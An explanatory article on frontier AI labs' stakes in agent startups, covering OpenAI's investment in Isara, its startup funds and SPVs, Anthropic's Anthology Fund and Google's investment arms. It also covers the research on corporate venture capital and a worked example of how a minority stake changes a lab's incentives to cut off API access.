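# When frontier AI labs invest in startups that build AI agents: governance, disclosure, competition and safety

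## What are strategic stakes in agent startups, and which AI labs hold them?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some of these labs, or funds that carry their names, also buy shares in much smaller companies, including startups that make AI agents. A shareholding is a strategic stake if the buyer wants something from it besides a financial return, such as a view of a new technology or a closer tie to a customer. Investment in startups by an operating company, rather than by a fund whose only business is investing, is called corporate venture capital. The practice predates these labs, and Intel has had an investment arm since 1991.

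An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions over many steps with little human direction. A bookkeeping agent, for example, might open the month's bank statements, match each payment to an invoice, write to a supplier about any payment that doesn't match, and post the entries. Most agent startups do not train the large model their products use. They pay a lab for API access, which lets them use the lab's model through its servers, and build the tools, instructions and checks around it. So a lab that invests in an agent startup may also be its supplier, and sometimes its competitor, since the labs sell agents too.

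In a multi-agent system, several AI agents divide a task, exchange messages and combine their results. Existing toolkits for building these systems, such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, typically coordinate a handful of agents on fairly structured work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI agents*. Isara, the startup OpenAI backed, wants to coordinate thousands of agents.

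### How a funding round sets a price

A young company that needs money usually creates new shares and sells them to investors in a funding round. The first is conventionally called the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. One investor, the lead, normally negotiates the price and main terms and often invests the most. The others invest on those terms.

The two sides agree on the company's value before the new money arrives, called the pre-money valuation, and divide it by the number of existing shares to get the price per share. The pre-money valuation plus the new money is the post-money valuation. The new investors' stake is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation.

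OpenAI's own fundraising is a convenient example because the company specified whether its valuation included the new investment. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The post-money valuation was therefore $840 billion, and the new investors' share was about 13.1 percent. More investors then joined, and the round reached $122 billion, the total given in a headline in VKTR's *Articles Tagged "OpenAI"*. At the same pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation rises to $852 billion and the share sold to 14.3 percent. Amazon's $50 billion investment in the round, once paid in full, comes to a little under 6 percent.

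A startup's valuation is only a rough guide to what the whole company would sell for, and it tends to be too high. Investors generally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees if the company sells for a low price. The valuation multiplies the price of these shares by the total number of shares, including ordinary shares, which lack this protection. That price also comes from one negotiation, sometimes with a single eager buyer.

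A minority stake is less than half of a company's shares and normally does not give its holder control. The stake shrinks if the company issues new shares and the holder does not buy any. For example, if a company sells 14.5 percent of itself in a funding round, an investor who held 10 percent and sat out the round ends up with about 8.6 percent, though the company now has more cash.

### Who actually buys the shares

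A lab can buy shares with its own cash, in which case they appear on its balance sheet and any gain or loss belongs to the lab. Often a fund buys the shares instead. Most venture funds are partnerships with two classes of partner. Limited partners supply nearly all the money and take no part in managing it, and this passivity shields them from the fund's debts. The general partner picks the companies, votes the shares and usually collects an annual fee plus part of the profits, commonly about a fifth.

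A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate legal entity set up to hold one or a few investments. If a fund manager has already put as much into a promising company as the main fund allows, they can form an SPV to raise more money for that company alone. Investors in an SPV generally know from the start which company their money will go to, whereas limited partners in an ordinary fund commit their money before they know what it will buy.

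The structure of a lab's stake determines who gains if the startup does well and who has the legal power to make decisions. Readers usually can't tell either from a news report that a lab "backed" a startup, and much remains unclear about even the best-known recent deal.

### The Isara deal

Eddie Zhang and Henry Gasztowtt started Isara in San Francisco in June 2025. Zhang had been an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, and Gasztowtt had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science at Oxford. They had already written a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning on how AI systems could cooperate to improve policymaking. The Next Web treats that paper as the intellectual basis of the firm. Both founders were 23 when the investment became public, and by then they had hired about a dozen researchers from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

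(One account, Shopifreaks' *Isara raises $94M at $650M valuation backed by OpenAI* (2026), puts the founding in June 2024. Christ Church gives 2025, and The Next Web's count of nine months before March 2026 agrees with it, so the earlier date is probably a slip.)

Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal first reported in late March 2026 that Isara had raised $94 million at a valuation of $650 million. The investors included OpenAI; the venture firm Amity Ventures; Michael Ovitz, a former chairman of the talent agency Creative Artists and an early investor in Uber; and the hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller. According to the one-line summary of Jin's story in Ben's Bites' *Isara, which aims to build software...*, Isara itself named OpenAI as a backer.

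Isara had no product on the market, but it had demonstrated about 2,000 agents working together to forecast the price of gold. According to Shopifreaks, the demonstration took place earlier in the year at a conference of the investment bank Allen & Company. In Isara's design, specialized agents communicate, split up the work, align on goals and produce one combined output. The founders planned to sell predictive modeling software to investment firms first, then expand into biotechnology and geopolitical analysis.

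The gold forecast is hard to assess because neither The Next Web nor Christ Church reports how accurate it was, over what period, or against what alternative. The number of agents is also a poor guide to the amount of independent judgment. Suppose each agent makes its own estimate, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible if they run on the same model and read the same news. Averaging 2,000 such estimates then removes only about half of the variance of a single agent's error, and the two-thousandth agent adds almost nothing. Isara therefore has to argue that its agents do different work and correct one another, so that the gain comes from how they are organized rather than how many there are. The Next Web warns that errors can instead cascade and agents can pursue conflicting objectives. It judges that turning this demonstration into a system that investment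 firms would trust with capital could use up the whole $94 million.

Investors were nonetheless paying similar prices for other startups like Isara. The Information, a technology news outlet, uses the term "neolabs" for research-heavy startups that are founded by alumni of the big labs and run more like private research institutes than businesses. It estimates, according to The Next Web, that investors had put more than $10 billion into neolabs by the time of Isara's round. By comparison, $650 million for two founders, a dozen researchers and a demonstration is high but not extreme.

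How much of the company investors bought in the round depends on whether the $650 million valuation includes the new money, which is unclear from the reports. Suppose, only for the arithmetic, that Isara had 10 million shares before the round.

| If $650 million is the value... | Value before the round | Price per share | New shares sold | New investors' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after the money came in | $556 million | $55.60 | 1.69 million | 14.5% |
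| before the money came in | $650 million | $65.00 | 1.45 million | 12.6% |

The hypothetical share count does not affect the range of 12.6 to 14.5 percent in the last column, which is the combined stake bought by all investors in the round. OpenAI's portion is undisclosed. Each $10 million it contributed would have bought between 1.3 and 1.5 percent. At least three other investors took part, so OpenAI must have bought less than 14.5 percent in this round, perhaps far less.

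Some coverage overstates OpenAI's role in the round. The Next Web correctly lists OpenAI as one investor among several, but then discusses its motives as if it had invested the full $94 million. *OpenAI Backs AI "Bot Army" Startup Isara in $94M Funding Round*, an article by Martin labelled "AI-Generated", says OpenAI led the round, a claim absent from the other accounts. The mistake matters for judging OpenAI's influence, because a lead investor with a 14 percent stake can ask for a board seat and veto rights that a small participant would not get.

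Even the whole sum would have been small change for OpenAI, less than a thousandth of the $110 billion it had announced the month before. (The Next Web sets the deal against a $300 billion valuation of OpenAI, which was already out of date. By November the reported figure was $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.)

Most coverage of Isara is about its funding round, and there are no later reports of a product, a paying customer or a new valuation.

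### OpenAI's funds and its own money

It is also unclear which of OpenAI's pools of money the Isara investment came from. OpenAI has at least three, and the oldest contains none of OpenAI's own money.

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in May 2021 as a $100 million fund. VCBeast's directory entry *OpenAI Startup Fund* reconstructs the fund's history from Form D notices, the short filings that US fund managers send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when they raise money privately. It lists a first sale to investors in October 2021, an offering of $150 million, and a final total of $175.25 million by May 2023. The money came from Microsoft and other partners of OpenAI. OpenAI provided its name, staff and early access to its models, but did not invest in the fund.

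*OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* calls the fund's structure unusual. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at first the fund's legal owner, and in 2024 control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had helped run it since 2021. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told the news site Axios that Altman's role had been temporary, to get the fund going quickly. By then the fund's gross assets exceeded $325 million, well above what its investors had put in.

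OpenAI and the fund are separate on paper but closely linked in practice. Exa's *How Much Did OpenAI Startup Fund Raise?* (2026) lists Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, alongside Hathaway as one of the fund's managers. OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I's *Form D* (2024) lists its business address as 3180 18th Street in San Francisco, which was OpenAI's headquarters at the time.

SPV I, the first of six, raised $10 million in February 2024. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) reports that a second followed in April with $15 million and a third in May with $5 million. The fifth, later that year, was the largest of the first five at a little over $44 million. Together, these four vehicles raised about $74 million. VCBeast reads the series as a sign that the manager was concentrating money in companies already doing well, which is the usual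 reason for an SPV. Those companies can't be identified from the vehicles' names.

The Information's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* counted at least 16 companies in the first fund's early period. OpenAI had just opened Converge, an accelerator (a short program that gives very young companies money and coaching), which had already invested in ten companies. Few of the fund's early holdings were what we would now call agent companies, because the models of the time could not yet carry a task through many steps. Mem, for example, takes notes, Speak teaches languages, and Descript edits audio and video. Later investments were closer to today's agents. In October 2023 the fund led an $8 million seed round in Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor. *OpenAI Startup Empire* records that it also co-led, with the venture firm General Catalyst,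 a $9 million seed round in Kick, whose agents automate bookkeeping. Harvey, another holding, sells AI tools to law firms and has moved from research and drafting toward agents that carry out legal work. The fund also holds stakes in the robotics companies Physical Intelligence, Figure AI and Norway's 1X, though whether a robot's control model counts as an agent is a judgment call.

These holdings also changed without any new investment, because the startups' products changed as the models improved. A fund that bought into a writing or coding assistant in 2023 may own part of an agent company in 2026, so any count of agent stakes depends on when it is made.

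According to *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an entry in the Everything Startups directory, reports in August 2026 described a second fund of $400 million. The reports said OpenAI was the sole investor and was looking for an experienced venture capitalist to lead the fund. The SEC notice behind VCBeast's entry is consistent with that size. It lists a fully sold $400 million offering, with a first sale on August 11, 2026 and Hathaway as the general partner. VCBeast still describes the fund family as having no OpenAI money, which fits only the first fund. Kate Clark had earlier reported in The Information's *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?* that OpenAI's representatives were telling investors about a much larger second fund and wanted an established investor to run it.

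The two funds share a general partner and have nearly the same name, but their profits go to different investors. Profits from the first fund go to Microsoft and the other partners, after whatever share the manager takes. OpenAI gains only indirectly, for example if a company in the fund buys more of its models. With the second fund, OpenAI itself receives the investment profits, as well as any indirect gains, and bears the losses.

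OpenAI also invests directly. In January 2026, it and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, together put $1 billion into SB Energy, a SoftBank-owned infrastructure developer, as part of a partnership to support OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Caproasia's chronology of SoftBank's dealings. SB Energy has nothing to do with agents, but the deal shows that OpenAI can take a stake without using a fund. In June 2026, OpenAI backed Poetic, a startup that automates underwriting, compliance and fraud work for financial firms such as AIG and SoFi. *OpenAI backs Poetic to automate underwriting and compliance* (Dina, 2026) reports that Poetic had raised $50 million and was valued at $500 million, but does not identify the investment vehicle OpenAI used.

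The directory Everything Startups lists Isara among the OpenAI Startup Fund's notable investments, but no other source confirms this. The second fund made its first sale in August, more than four months after the Isara round became public, so it cannot have supplied the money in March, although OpenAI could have moved the shares into it later. That leaves the first fund, an SPV or OpenAI's own cash as the source. If it was the first fund, OpenAI may own no part of Isara. The directory gives the fund's usual check as $1 million to $25 million, and a check at the top of that range would have bought less than 4 percent of the company. This estimate is weak because the directory may be wrong about the fund holding a stake in Isara.

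### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic began investing in startups later, and its publicly known investments total far less. Its first known direct stake came in April 2025, when it put $1 million into Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI models. That was 2 percent of a $50 million round. Goodfire is not an agent company, and the investment looks more like a sign of interest in the research than a financial position.

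Anthropic does not acquire stakes in startups through the Anthology Fund, although its name is prominently attached to the program. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and a large investor in Anthropic, set up the $100 million fund with Anthropic in July 2024. Menlo provides the money and holds the shares. Anthropic supports the startups as a supplier, contributing credits (prepaid use of its models) and access to its models and staff. Because Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, it also profits through those shares when a startup it has funded spends heavily on Anthropic's models.

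Anthology resembles OpenAI's first fund in that outsiders supply the money and the lab supplies the access. But people close to OpenAI manage that fund, while Anthology's manager is an independent firm that answers to its own investors.

Google is harder to classify because its investment arms predate the current generation of AI, and most were not set up to serve its AI lab. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, is the sole limited partner of both GV, which began as Google Ventures in 2009, and CapitalG, which invests in larger, later-stage companies. Both firms make their own investment decisions and say they invest for financial return. On a strict reading, many of their holdings are therefore not strategic stakes, although the profits go to the company that owns the lab. GV led a $100 million round in Harvey in 2024. The same year, CapitalG co-led the $56 million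 seed round of /dev/agents, a startup that set out to build an operating system for agents.

Google's AI Futures Fund, which opened in May 2025, fits the description of a strategic investor much better. It offers startups early access to Google DeepMind's models, cloud credits and help from Google's staff, and Google sometimes buys shares in them too. In 2025 the fund joined a $250 million round for Replit, whose main product is an agent that writes and runs software from a plain description.

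The OpenAI Startup Fund has invested in both Harvey and Physical Intelligence. GV has also invested in Harvey, and CapitalG in Physical Intelligence. A stake held by one lab's fund evidently does not stop a startup from selling shares to a rival lab's parent, and a startup with several such owners may depend less on any one of them.

The table compares the investment vehicles. Its last column lists companies each vehicle has bought shares in at some point. A vehicle may no longer hold those shares, since later sales are seldom made public.

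| Vehicle | Whose money | Who decides | Size | Agent companies bought into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Startup Fund I (2021) | Microsoft and other OpenAI partners | Ian Hathaway as general partner, since 2024 | $175.25 million | Anysphere (Cursor), Kick, Harvey |
| OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs I to VI | Outside investors | The fund's manager | About $74 million in four of the six | Undisclosed |
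| OpenAI Startup Fund II (2026) | OpenAI alone, reportedly | Hathaway as general partner; OpenAI reportedly seeking a new lead | $400 million | None known |
| OpenAI directly | OpenAI | OpenAI | No fixed size | None confirmed; Isara and Poetic are possible |
| Anthropic directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | $1 million in Goodfire; no total known | None known |
| Anthology Fund (2024) | Menlo Ventures | Menlo Ventures | $100 million | None for Anthropic, since Menlo holds the shares |
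| GV | Alphabet | GV's partners | Many billions, mostly outside AI | Harvey |
| CapitalG | Alphabet | CapitalG's partners | Many billions, mostly outside AI | /dev/agents |
| Google AI Futures Fund (2025) | Google | Google | No fixed size | Replit |

OpenAI fills four of the nine rows partly because its funds have filed notices with the SEC and partly because reporters follow it closely. A lab that buys shares directly in a private company leaves no such record, so Anthropic's short entry is weak evidence that it holds little.

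### Acquisitions, and the companies that own parts of the labs

Labs also buy startups outright, and these acquisitions are often confused with minority investments in headlines. In an acquisition, the lab takes all the shares and the startup stops being independent. Its staff normally become the lab's employees, and no other shareholders remain whose interests could conflict with the lab's. OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy Neptune, which makes tools for tracking model training, and in 2026 it acquired Promptfoo, which tests AI applications for security flaws, and Astral, which makes tools for programmers. A startup that sells only a minority stake keeps, at least in principle, its own board, its other investors and its freedom to deal with the lab's rivals.

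Some cases fall between the two. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. That is a minority stake, but few people would call Scale independent afterward. A lab can also hire a startup's team without buying any shares, as Anthropic did in August 2025 with the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop. The OpenAI Startup Fund had a stake in Humanloop, but it gave OpenAI no control over whether they left.

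Cloud and chip companies invest far more in the labs than the labs invest in startups. Google holds about 14 percent of Anthropic. Amazon does not publish its percentage, but estimates in Fortune (2026) put it in the middle to high teens, worth between $135 billion and $160 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Part of Amazon's holding began as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. In April 2026, Alphabet agreed to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic, $10 billion of it immediately and the rest if Anthropic met performance targets, according to SmartAsset's history of Anthropic's funding. By comparison, OpenAI's two funds and four of its SPVs are known to have raised about $650 million in total, roughly half of one percent of the value of Google's stake in Anthropic in May 2026.

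Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, much as a lab may sell model access to an agent startup and own part of that startup. Regulators, courts and stock exchange rules have forced far more disclosure about cloud companies' stakes in labs than about labs' stakes in startups, and the cloud deals are a reasonably good guide to the mechanics of the startup deals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by its strategic business partners, which shows that a very large stake can come without a vote. The cloud deals are a much less reliable guide to bargaining power, because Anthropic has two cloud giants competing for its business and was worth hundreds of billions of dollars when it agreed its latest terms with them, while Isara had about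 fourteen people and nothing yet to sell.

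## Why does a lab invest in an agent startup, and how does the stake change its incentives?

Labs rarely explain why they invested in a particular startup. The Next Web offers reasons for OpenAI's investment in Isara but quotes nobody from OpenAI, so these reasons are the outlet's own inferences. Better evidence comes from other industries, where economists have followed hundreds of corporate investors over several decades. That evidence applies only partly to AI labs, because the data end years before anyone sold AI agents, and most of the startups studied probably did not rely on their investor for anything as essential as the model that an AI agent runs on.

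### What the lab stands to gain

Financial return is a weak motive for a company of OpenAI's size. Suppose OpenAI bought 4 percent of Isara and the startup's value then rose tenfold, to $6.5 billion. The stake would be worth $260 million, or about 0.02 percent of the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported for OpenAI.

When new investors pay more per share, existing shareholders can revalue their own shares and report the difference as a gain without selling any. Amazon told Fortune that it marked up its Anthropic holding because of Anthropic's Series G round and the conversion of some of its notes into preferred stock. A lab's stakes in startups can produce the same kind of gain, though the sums are far smaller than for the cloud companies that own parts of the labs.

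A more plausible motive is to get an early look at methods the lab is not pursuing itself. The Next Web compares the Isara investment to cheap insurance, since it would give OpenAI some exposure if coordinating agents on a large scale turned out to need a design developed outside the company. It also reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were all shipping multi-agent features at the time. Isara is betting that thousands of agents need a fundamentally different architecture.

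Good evidence supports this motive in other industries. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2020) studied 381 venture units that US public companies started between 1980 and 2006, and tested three explanations for them: managers were building empires, companies wanted financial returns, or companies wanted technology they lacked.

Companies tended to start venture units after their own research had weakened. When a company's count of new patents fell by one standard deviation, its chance of starting a unit that year was about 26 percent higher than usual. A similar fall in the quality of its patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, raised the chance by 34 percent. These are increases on a small base, since few companies start a venture unit in any given year. Weak shareholder oversight, which would have suggested empire building, did not predict which companies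 started a unit.

The companies' choice of startups also suggested that they were investing for the technology. They favored startups in related fields whose patents had few citations in common with their own, so they were investing in work they did not already know well. They became more likely to cite a startup's patents only after investing in it. Ma found no such increase among similar companies in the same industries that had not invested.

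Labs match only part of this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic invest in startups while their own research is moving quickly, so a decline in their own ideas probably isn't what prompts them to invest. Patents also capture little of what AI researchers do. But even a lab whose research is going well has limited staff and computing power, so it can't pursue every approach. A small stake lets it keep watching an approach it has passed over, although how much it sees depends on the contract.

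The Next Web also suggests that OpenAI wanted to stay close to Eddie Zhang and his team. This is plausible but hard to test. Investing for this reason can also make it harder for a lab to keep its staff. Some of Isara's researchers came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's money may have helped pay for recruiting them, and researchers who expect the lab to back them after they leave have one less reason to stay.

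### Paying for shares with tokens

The motive with the clearest public evidence is to increase demand for the lab's own models. Henry Chesbrough, who studies corporate innovation, called an investment strategic if a company makes it to raise the sales and profit of its own business, according to Global Venturing's *Balancing strategic and financial value*. An offer Sam Altman made in May 2026 closely fits that definition. At a Y Combinator event, he offered every startup in the accelerator's current class $2 million worth of OpenAI tokens in exchange for equity (Bort, 2026, *Sam Altman makes 'mic drop' offer to every Y Combinator startup*). Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and labs charge for API access by the token.

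OpenAI offered $2 million in AI credits to each of about 169 startups, according to The Daily Star's *Altman offers $2 million in AI credits to Y Combinator startups*. If all of them accepted, OpenAI would provide $338 million of usage at list prices and get an uncapped SAFE from each startup in return. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, gives an investor shares at the startup's next priced round instead of immediately. A cap would set a maximum valuation used to calculate the number of shares. Without one, OpenAI's $2 million converts at whatever price the next investors agree to. OpenAI gets roughly 5 percent of the startup if those investors value it at $40 million before their own money goes in, and 2 percent if they value it at $100 million.

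OpenAI pays less for these shares than a cash investor would. If serving a dollar's worth of tokens costs it 50 cents (an invented figure), the full allotment costs $1 million, and less if a startup closes before using all its tokens. The startups also build their products on OpenAI's models. Konduparty reports that critics quickly raised concerns about lock-in, founders' loss of control and the dilution of their shares. Lock-in can happen without an exclusive contract, because a team that has written its instructions, tests and tools around one model has to redo some of that work to switch, and free tokens give it little reason to switch early.

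The Anthology Fund puts less weight on model usage. Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) says that companies do not have to use Anthropic's models, and the fund's holdings include OpenRouter, which gives developers a single interface to many labs' models. But the fund makes some investments because they have "strategic benefit to Anthropic". Menlo Ventures' *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (2025) lists new uses of Claude, Anthropic's model, among the things the fund looks for. Founders get $30,000 in Anthropic credits, a small fraction of OpenAI's offer.

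### Buying the company later

A stake can also be a step toward an acquisition. *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies* examined startups bought by 61 leading corporate investors from 1987 through 2003. One in five was already in the buyer's venture portfolio.

These purchases destroyed significant value for the buyers' shareholders, even though the same companies did well when they bought startups in which they had no stake. So owning part of a company beforehand does not seem to make a buyer better at judging what the rest is worth. A minority stake also does not by itself give a lab the right to buy the remaining shares. Unless a contract grants that right, the "option" consists of familiarity with the company and a relationship with its founders.

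More generally, the strategic benefits that investors announce can be hard to find in the data. The meta-analysis *Dumb money or smart money*, which pools the results of many earlier studies, found that corporate investors' strategic returns did not significantly exceed their financial ones. The startups gained significantly less value than the corporations, both strategically and financially.

### What the startup stands to gain

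Founders can get money from many investors, so a lab has to offer something more. Credits are the simplest addition, and they matter most to a company whose product runs many agents for long periods. Early access to models can be worth more than credits, because a startup that knows what the next model will do can avoid spending six months on a feature the model will soon make unnecessary.

Contact with the lab's staff offers some of the same benefit. At an Anthology event in September 2025, 60 founders heard from Anthropic's head of API product, the creator of its coding agent, and Ben Mann, a co-founder. Mann urged them to build products that improve greatly as the underlying models do.

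The lab's name may also help a startup raise its next round. Menlo Ventures says Anthology companies raise later rounds at nearly two to three times the rate of other companies. That is weak evidence, because the figure is Menlo's own and Menlo picked companies it expected to do well, some of which would have raised later rounds without Anthropic's name.

Academic studies face the same problem but have better ways to handle it. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compared 462 venture-backed companies that had at least one corporate investor with 1,667 backed only by independent venture funds. All 2,129 companies went public between 1980 and 2004.

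In the three years before going public, the corporate-backed companies produced 26.9 percent more patents than the others, and later patents cited theirs 17.6 percent more often. In the four years beginning with the offering year, they produced 44.9 percent more. They were also younger, riskier and less profitable, so corporations had not simply picked mature companies with research to show. When the economists matched companies on many characteristics, the differences were still about 25 percent before the offering and 45 percent after.

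Companies that go public are the survivors, so Chemmanur and colleagues also looked at a broader group of venture-backed startups, including those that other companies bought or investors wrote off. Startups whose first investor was a corporation had similar patent records at the time of that investment to those whose first investor was an independent fund, but pulled ahead over the next five years. The researchers suggest this happened because corporations understood the technology better when it was close to their own and gave struggling projects more time. They think the investors caused most of the difference but can't rule out that corporations chose better startups.

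A lab's knowledge of its own models could plausibly help an agent startup in the same way. The results are little evidence of how much it would help, because they are based on patent counts for companies founded decades ago, and many software startups don't seek patents.

Corporate venture funds can also have a conflict of interest. Chemmanur and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which 68 percent of these funds did not pay their managers the usual share of investment profits. They typically paid a salary and a bonus that depended on the parent company's performance. This arrangement can make managers patient with failure but also tempt them to favor the parent over the startup. An earlier model by the economist Thomas Hellmann, which the study discusses, predicts that founders will avoid a corporate investor if they expect to compete with its parent. Many agent startups expect to compete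 with the labs that could invest in them.

Corporate investors may not stay long. In Ma's sample, half of the corporate venture units stopped making new investments within about four years, typically as the parent company's own research recovered. Independent funds usually run for ten years. A startup that counts on a lab for its next round therefore needs the lab's priorities to stay the same.

### A claim on profit is different from control

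A stake also changes what the lab gains or loses by treating the startup well. The standard framework, from *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000), separates financial interest, which is the investor's claim on a company's profit, from corporate control, which is the power to make or influence the company's decisions. An investor can have a lot of one and little of the other.

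Anthropic's planned share structure shows that a share's voting power can be very different from its claim on profit. Its business partners hold non-voting shares that have the same claim on profit as ordinary shares. A single Class F share, held by a company that the co-founders set up, will carry 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profit.

Owning part of a startup affects a lab's own decisions because the lab bears part of any harm it does to the startup, even if it can't tell the founders what to do. Control lets the lab influence the startup's decisions, but it is much harder to say how much control comes with a given shareholding. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) described knowledge of how ownership turns into control as still unsettled.

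### A worked example

Suppose a lab sells API access to an agent startup and also sells a competing agent. For each of the startup's customers, the lab earns $20 of profit on API access and the startup earns $40. When a customer uses the lab's agent instead, the lab earns $60. If the lab cut the startup off, half of the startup's customers would move to the lab's agent.

With no stake, the lab gains by cutting the startup off. For each of the startup's customers, the lab loses $20 of API profit but gains an average of $30, which is half of $60. If the lab owns 25 percent of the startup, it also loses a quarter of the startup's $40, or $10. Its total loss is then $30, so it breaks even. With any larger stake, the lab loses money by cutting the startup off.

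The same stake gives the lab more reason to cut off the startup's competitors. Suppose another company sells a similar agent and buys API access from the lab, which again makes a profit of $20 per customer. If the lab cut this company off, 20 percent of its customers would move to the lab's agent and 30 percent to the startup's.

If the lab cut off the competitor, it would lose $20 per customer. It would gain back $12 from customers who moved to its own agent (20 percent of $60) and $6 from those who moved to the portfolio company, which would need more API access (30 percent of $20). Without a stake, the lab would therefore lose $2 per customer overall. A stake adds the lab's share of the portfolio company's extra profit, which is $12 (30 percent of $40) multiplied by the size of the stake. Since $2 is one sixth of $12, the lab gains by cutting off the competitor once its stake exceeds one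 sixth.

| Lab's stake | Lab's net gain from cutting off the portfolio company | Lab's net gain from cutting off its competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$10.00 | −$2.00 |
| 10% | +$6.00 | −$0.80 |
| 16.7% (one sixth) | +$3.33 | $0 |
| 20% | +$2.00 | +$0.40 |
| 25% | $0 | +$1.00 |
| 40% | −$6.00 | +$2.80 |

Each column assumes the lab cuts off only one company. At 20 percent, the lab gains slightly from cutting off either one, but it can't simply add the two gains, because a portfolio company without a model could not take on its competitor's customers.

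A lab can favor a startup it has invested in without controlling it, because the lab already decides who gets access to its API. The stake gives the lab a financial reason to maintain the startup's access and restrict its competitors' access, which is why such stakes concern competition authorities.

### What the example leaves out

The result depends most on whether the startup can move to another lab's model. A lab with no stake profits from cutting the startup off only if more than a third of the startup's customers move to the lab, since a third of $60 is the $20 of API profit it would lose. If the startup could switch quickly and lost only a tenth of its customers to the lab, the lab would gain $6 and lose $20, so it would have no reason to cut the startup off, with or without a stake.

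The example also leaves out the other half of the startup's customers. Suppose a fifth of all its customers went to a competitor that buys API access from the same lab. The lab would earn another $4, so removing the gain would take a 35 percent stake. But the cut-off could also hurt the lab's reputation, as other developers might fear being next and move their business elsewhere. If that cost the lab another $10 for each of the startup's customers, the gain would disappear even without a stake.

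A young startup may have no profit to share, but a lab that harms it could still lose money because its shares would be worth less. Isara had no product on the market when OpenAI invested, so a calculation based only on current profit would miss this loss and put the cost of harming Isara at zero. The value of the shares depends on profits that investors hope for later. The lab therefore has some reason to avoid harming the startup, but how much depends on whether it believes in the valuation.

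The lab must also own the claim itself. In the example, a stake held through the first OpenAI Startup Fund would count as close to zero for OpenAI, whatever percentage the fund held, because the fund contains none of OpenAI's money.

A lab can also charge more, which is milder than a cut-off. If the lab in the example raises the portfolio company's API price by $1 per customer and nothing else changes, it collects $1, but its quarter share of the startup's profit falls by 25 cents. If it raises the competitor's price instead, it keeps the full dollar, and some of the customers the competitor loses may go to the portfolio company.

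Incentives also change when a customer owns part of its supplier. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* models such stakes when they carry no control, and finds that they can raise the prices final buyers pay. The customer shares in the supplier's profit from sales to its competitors, so it has less reason to compete with them for business.

A lab that controls the startup may also block a change that would save the startup money. Suppose another lab offers a model that would save the startup $25 per customer, but switching would end the first lab's $20 of API profit per customer. Someone who owned all of both businesses would make the switch, because the saving is larger than the loss. A lab that controlled the startup but owned only 25 percent would get $6.25 of the saving and lose $20, so it would block the switch, and the other shareholders would miss out on $18.75 per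 customer. Salop and O'Brien found a similar problem among direct competitors, where control combined with a small claim on profit can do more harm than a full merger.

Hunold and Schluetter apply this reasoning to suppliers and their customers. They assume that a company influenced by an investor takes the investor's profit into account, as it would if it owned part of the investor. They show that once an investor has influence, it can matter much less whether the supplier owns part of the customer or the reverse.

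Most of the stakes that labs are known to hold are too small to reverse either decision in the example. The investors in Isara's round together bought at most 14.5 percent of the company. Even if OpenAI had bought all of that, it would still gain about $4 per customer by cutting off the portfolio company and lose about 26 cents by cutting off the competitor. Other figures would give other thresholds, but a claim on a few percent of a startup's profit will change a lab's decision only if the decision was already close.

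The cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic are closer to the thresholds. Google holds about 14 percent, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a cap of 12 percent on Amazon's stake. That cap is hard to reconcile with Fortune's higher estimate.

### Do labs pay for their own revenue?

A lab that invests in its customers can be accused of funding its own revenue. Suppose a lab puts $10 million into a startup, and the startup spends $6 million of it on the lab's API. The lab reports $6 million of revenue, and investors who value the lab partly on its growth may pay more for its shares. The startup can also point to a famous backer when it raises its next round. Both companies look more successful before the startup has sold anything to an outside customer.

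When a lab trades tokens for equity, it supplies its service directly instead of investing cash that the startup then spends on the service, so no cash has to change hands. US accounting rules generally let a company that receives shares for a service count their fair value as revenue as it delivers the service.

The best reply is that where the startup's first payment came from matters less than whether the startup has paying customers. If it uses the $6 million of API access to serve customers who pay it $8 million, the lab's revenue reflects real demand. If it has hardly any customers, the lab has mostly bought its own product. The $6 million looks the same in the lab's accounts either way, so revenue alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. A better test is whether the startup keeps buying API access after the investment or the credits run out.

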